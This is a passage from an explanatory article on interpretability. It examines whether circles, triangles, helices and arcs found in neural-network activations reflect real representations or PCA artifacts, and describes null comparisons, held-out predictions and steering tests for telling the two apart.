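A circle suggests a quantity that varies continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent something like Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL by fitting a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved the activation at layer 2 along this curve at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly. An earlier study also found smooth changes, but it steered near the output, so its result doesn't show that the model represents the points between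 days.

They also looked for something those points might represent. Clock times in Llama-3.1-8B shifted the activations towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the curve changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length outside the plane, along the observed difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

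Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the circle to the other day, so they didn't fill the gaps either.

In ordinary web text, the activations for the seven days formed separate clusters once the effect of the preceding text was removed. In the raw activations, the typical distance between a point and the average for its day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, which made the gaps between days look full. Gupta and colleagues substituted all seven days in turn into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the typical distance to 0.23 times the radius, and the seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole circle, which made the values look continuous in a plot of the raw activations.

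The results favour seven separate states, but they don't rule out continuous representations of other concepts. Days are already discrete, and the researchers suggest colour as a better test. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity around a point may not reliably show that the model normally uses that point.

### A triangle of beliefs

The triangle in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger theoretical basis, because the researchers predicted its shape before they looked at the activations. They trained the toy transformer that Emneby and colleagues later used to test probes. The transformer predicts the next letter (A, B or C) produced by a random process with three hidden states. To do this as well as possible, it has to track the probability of each state.

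For example, suppose that the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time, and that each state produces its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. A predictor that starts with equal probabilities for the three states updates them to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after the letter A. If B follows, they become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The probabilities for all possible sequences in the experiment form a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale, when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

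Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the plane in the activations that best matched these probabilities, and the fractal appeared there. Because they had used the probabilities to choose the plane, they ran several checks. A plane fitted to 20% of the data showed the same pattern in the other 80%. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the regression placed all the points near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's architecture alone.

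In this process, the next-letter probabilities have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs, so the network might represent only its predictions. A second process with 36 distinct beliefs tests this possibility, because many of its beliefs imply the same prediction. Distances between the activations projected by the regression matched the distances between beliefs much better (R² = 0.95) than those between predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the regression needed activations from all layers, since the last layer alone didn't contain the whole pattern.

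These checks don't test whether the network uses the plane. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the plot from the unregularized probe, which failed to steer, showed an almost perfect triangle, while the planes where steering worked showed a distorted one.

### A helix in a network trained on atomic nuclei

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learned a vector for each number. In the first three principal components, the vectors for successive neutron numbers formed a helix.

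The researchers projected the vectors onto the leading components, set the rest to zero and ran the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most of its accuracy. They also fitted a helix to the dots and checked how changing its dimensions affected the predictions. Lengthening the helix raised or lowered all the predicted energies by the same amount, while increasing its radius made the curve of predictions bend more sharply. Both effects resemble terms in a standard formula from nuclear physics.

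The interventions show that the network responds to positions in this space. They are weaker evidence for the helix itself, because the researchers fitted it to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix. PCA also tends to produce waves from ordered numbers, a problem that Kitouni and colleagues discuss.

### An arc from a random walk

In a random walk, each point is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when it has many steps and the space has many more dimensions than that. After t of n steps, the coordinate on component k is proportional to

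(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²k²)

The first principal component of the random walk explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A plot of the first two looks like a good summary of the data, although every step was random.

If the first coordinate is x = cos(πt/n), the second is (2x² − 1)/2, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the dots lie on a parabola. A plot of components 2 and 3 is even more misleading, because the middle two thirds of the walk form a closed loop that is nearly as high as it is wide. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

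Four points are enough to see the arc. Start at the corner of a cube and take one step along each axis:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)

The first two principal components explain 68% and 20% of the variance, and the dots are at

(0.85, 0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (−0.85, 0.35)

They form a U.

The bend is present in the high-dimensional path before projection. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. If the ends of a long random walk are 100 units apart, the midpoint is about 71 units from each end, compared with 50 on a straight line. The path bends everywhere, but in no particular plane, and PCA picks the plane in which the overall bend is largest. It would be a mistake to interpret the second component as another property of the data that is high at both ends of the sequence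 and low in the middle.

### Horseshoes and false oscillations

Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect when it appears in ordered data. It doesn't require a random process. Suppose a network represents the numbers 0 to 3 with three features that stand for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". The activations are then the four corners of the cube in the example above, so the plot shows a single ordered quantity as a U.

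The bend can be stronger if each item shares features only with its close neighbours. Items 20 places apart are then as different as items 40 places apart, and the ends of the arc can curl inwards. A plot of activations for years, ages or positions in a text may show this arc even if the network represents only their order.

Items whose order loops back to the start, such as weekdays, form a circle instead. If a random walk in a high-dimensional space returns to its starting point after seven steps, the first two components each explain about a third of the variance on average, and the dots form a regular heptagon. Dots also lie on a circle whenever the similarity between two items depends only on how far apart they are around a cycle and close neighbours are the most similar. The circle of weekdays is therefore good evidence that the model represents neighbouring days as similar, but that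 similarity alone is enough to produce the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that correlations in the training data can produce such arrangements.

PCA can also produce waves from signals that have no rhythm. Shinn demonstrated this and called the waves phantom oscillations, as Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The waves arise in brain recordings and other data that vary smoothly over time or space, and in short signals whose start times vary slightly between recordings.

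Small shifts are enough. Take a signal f(t) that rises once and falls again. If it arrives later by a small amount s, it becomes approximately

f(t) − s·f′(t)

where f′ is the slope. The recordings differ mainly by multiples of f′, so f′ is the shape of the first component. The slope is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls, which looks like one cycle of a wave. The same could happen with a language model if a researcher recorded how strongly a feature responds at each token, and the response peaked a few tokens earlier in some texts than in others.

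According to Kitouni and colleagues, each component in a false oscillation has its own frequency, and the slowest waves explain the most variance. A helix needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. The researchers also point out that the vectors for even and odd proton numbers separate in their plots. This separation is better evidence of real structure than the network's accuracy with a few components. Smooth data would not alternate from one number to the next, but a false oscillation would also lie in the leading components, so the accuracy does not rule one out.

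### Comparing the shape with a matched null

A null dataset lacks the structure being tested for but resembles the real data in other ways. To make one from ordered activations, a researcher can take the steps from each item to the next, reverse a random half of them and add the steps up again, then rerun PCA on the result. If all the steps are perpendicular, as in a random walk, reversing some of them leaves every distance unchanged and the same arc appears. If the curve disappears, it depended on the directions of the steps relative to one another.

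Levinson searched for belief triangles in Gemma-2-9B, extending the work of Shai and colleagues to a model trained on ordinary text. He grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidates. He also screened random groups of features as null data, and three of them passed, so the shape alone was not sufficient evidence.

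He then tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed for activations near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three null groups did. However, the null groups had 17 to 51 features, compared with 4 to 26 in the candidates. A larger group has more single features to choose from, so its best one is harder to beat.

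### Predicting unseen items

Held-out data can test a shape only if a false curve would fail the test. Predicting that a held-out Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday is too weak, since any smooth arrangement would pass. A better prediction for a circle is that it closes, with Sunday as close to Monday in the full space as Monday is to Tuesday. In an open random walk, the first and last points are usually the furthest apart. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest round trip through the seven day averages follows the calendar, which would be unlikely by chance because there are 360 possible round trips.

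If a plot shows a helix or a wave, the researcher can rerun PCA on half of the items. The waves from a random walk always stretch to fit the data, so their period halves when there are half as many steps. If the vectors for neutron numbers repeat with a fixed period, that period should be the same whether the analysis includes 80 numbers or 160.

### Moving along the shape

Interventions can test whether the network responds to the shape as expected, including at points where there are no data. Steering from one known point to another is a weaker test, because it would also succeed if the network had only separate states with nothing between them.

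Levinson steered Gemma-2-9B towards different corners of each shape and had another language model judge whether the text matched the description of the target corner. Groups from null data scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the candidates he tested scored no higher. The best candidate scored 0.42 and was the only one with both a clearly positive steering result and success in the prediction test. Its three corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person.

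Steering worked between the third-person and first-person corners, but the judge could rarely recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. Near the corners, position in the triangle predicted the next token better than single features did, but this was not true in the interior, where a mixture of three states should matter most. The evidence for this group therefore supports a line between two kinds of text better than it supports a triangle.
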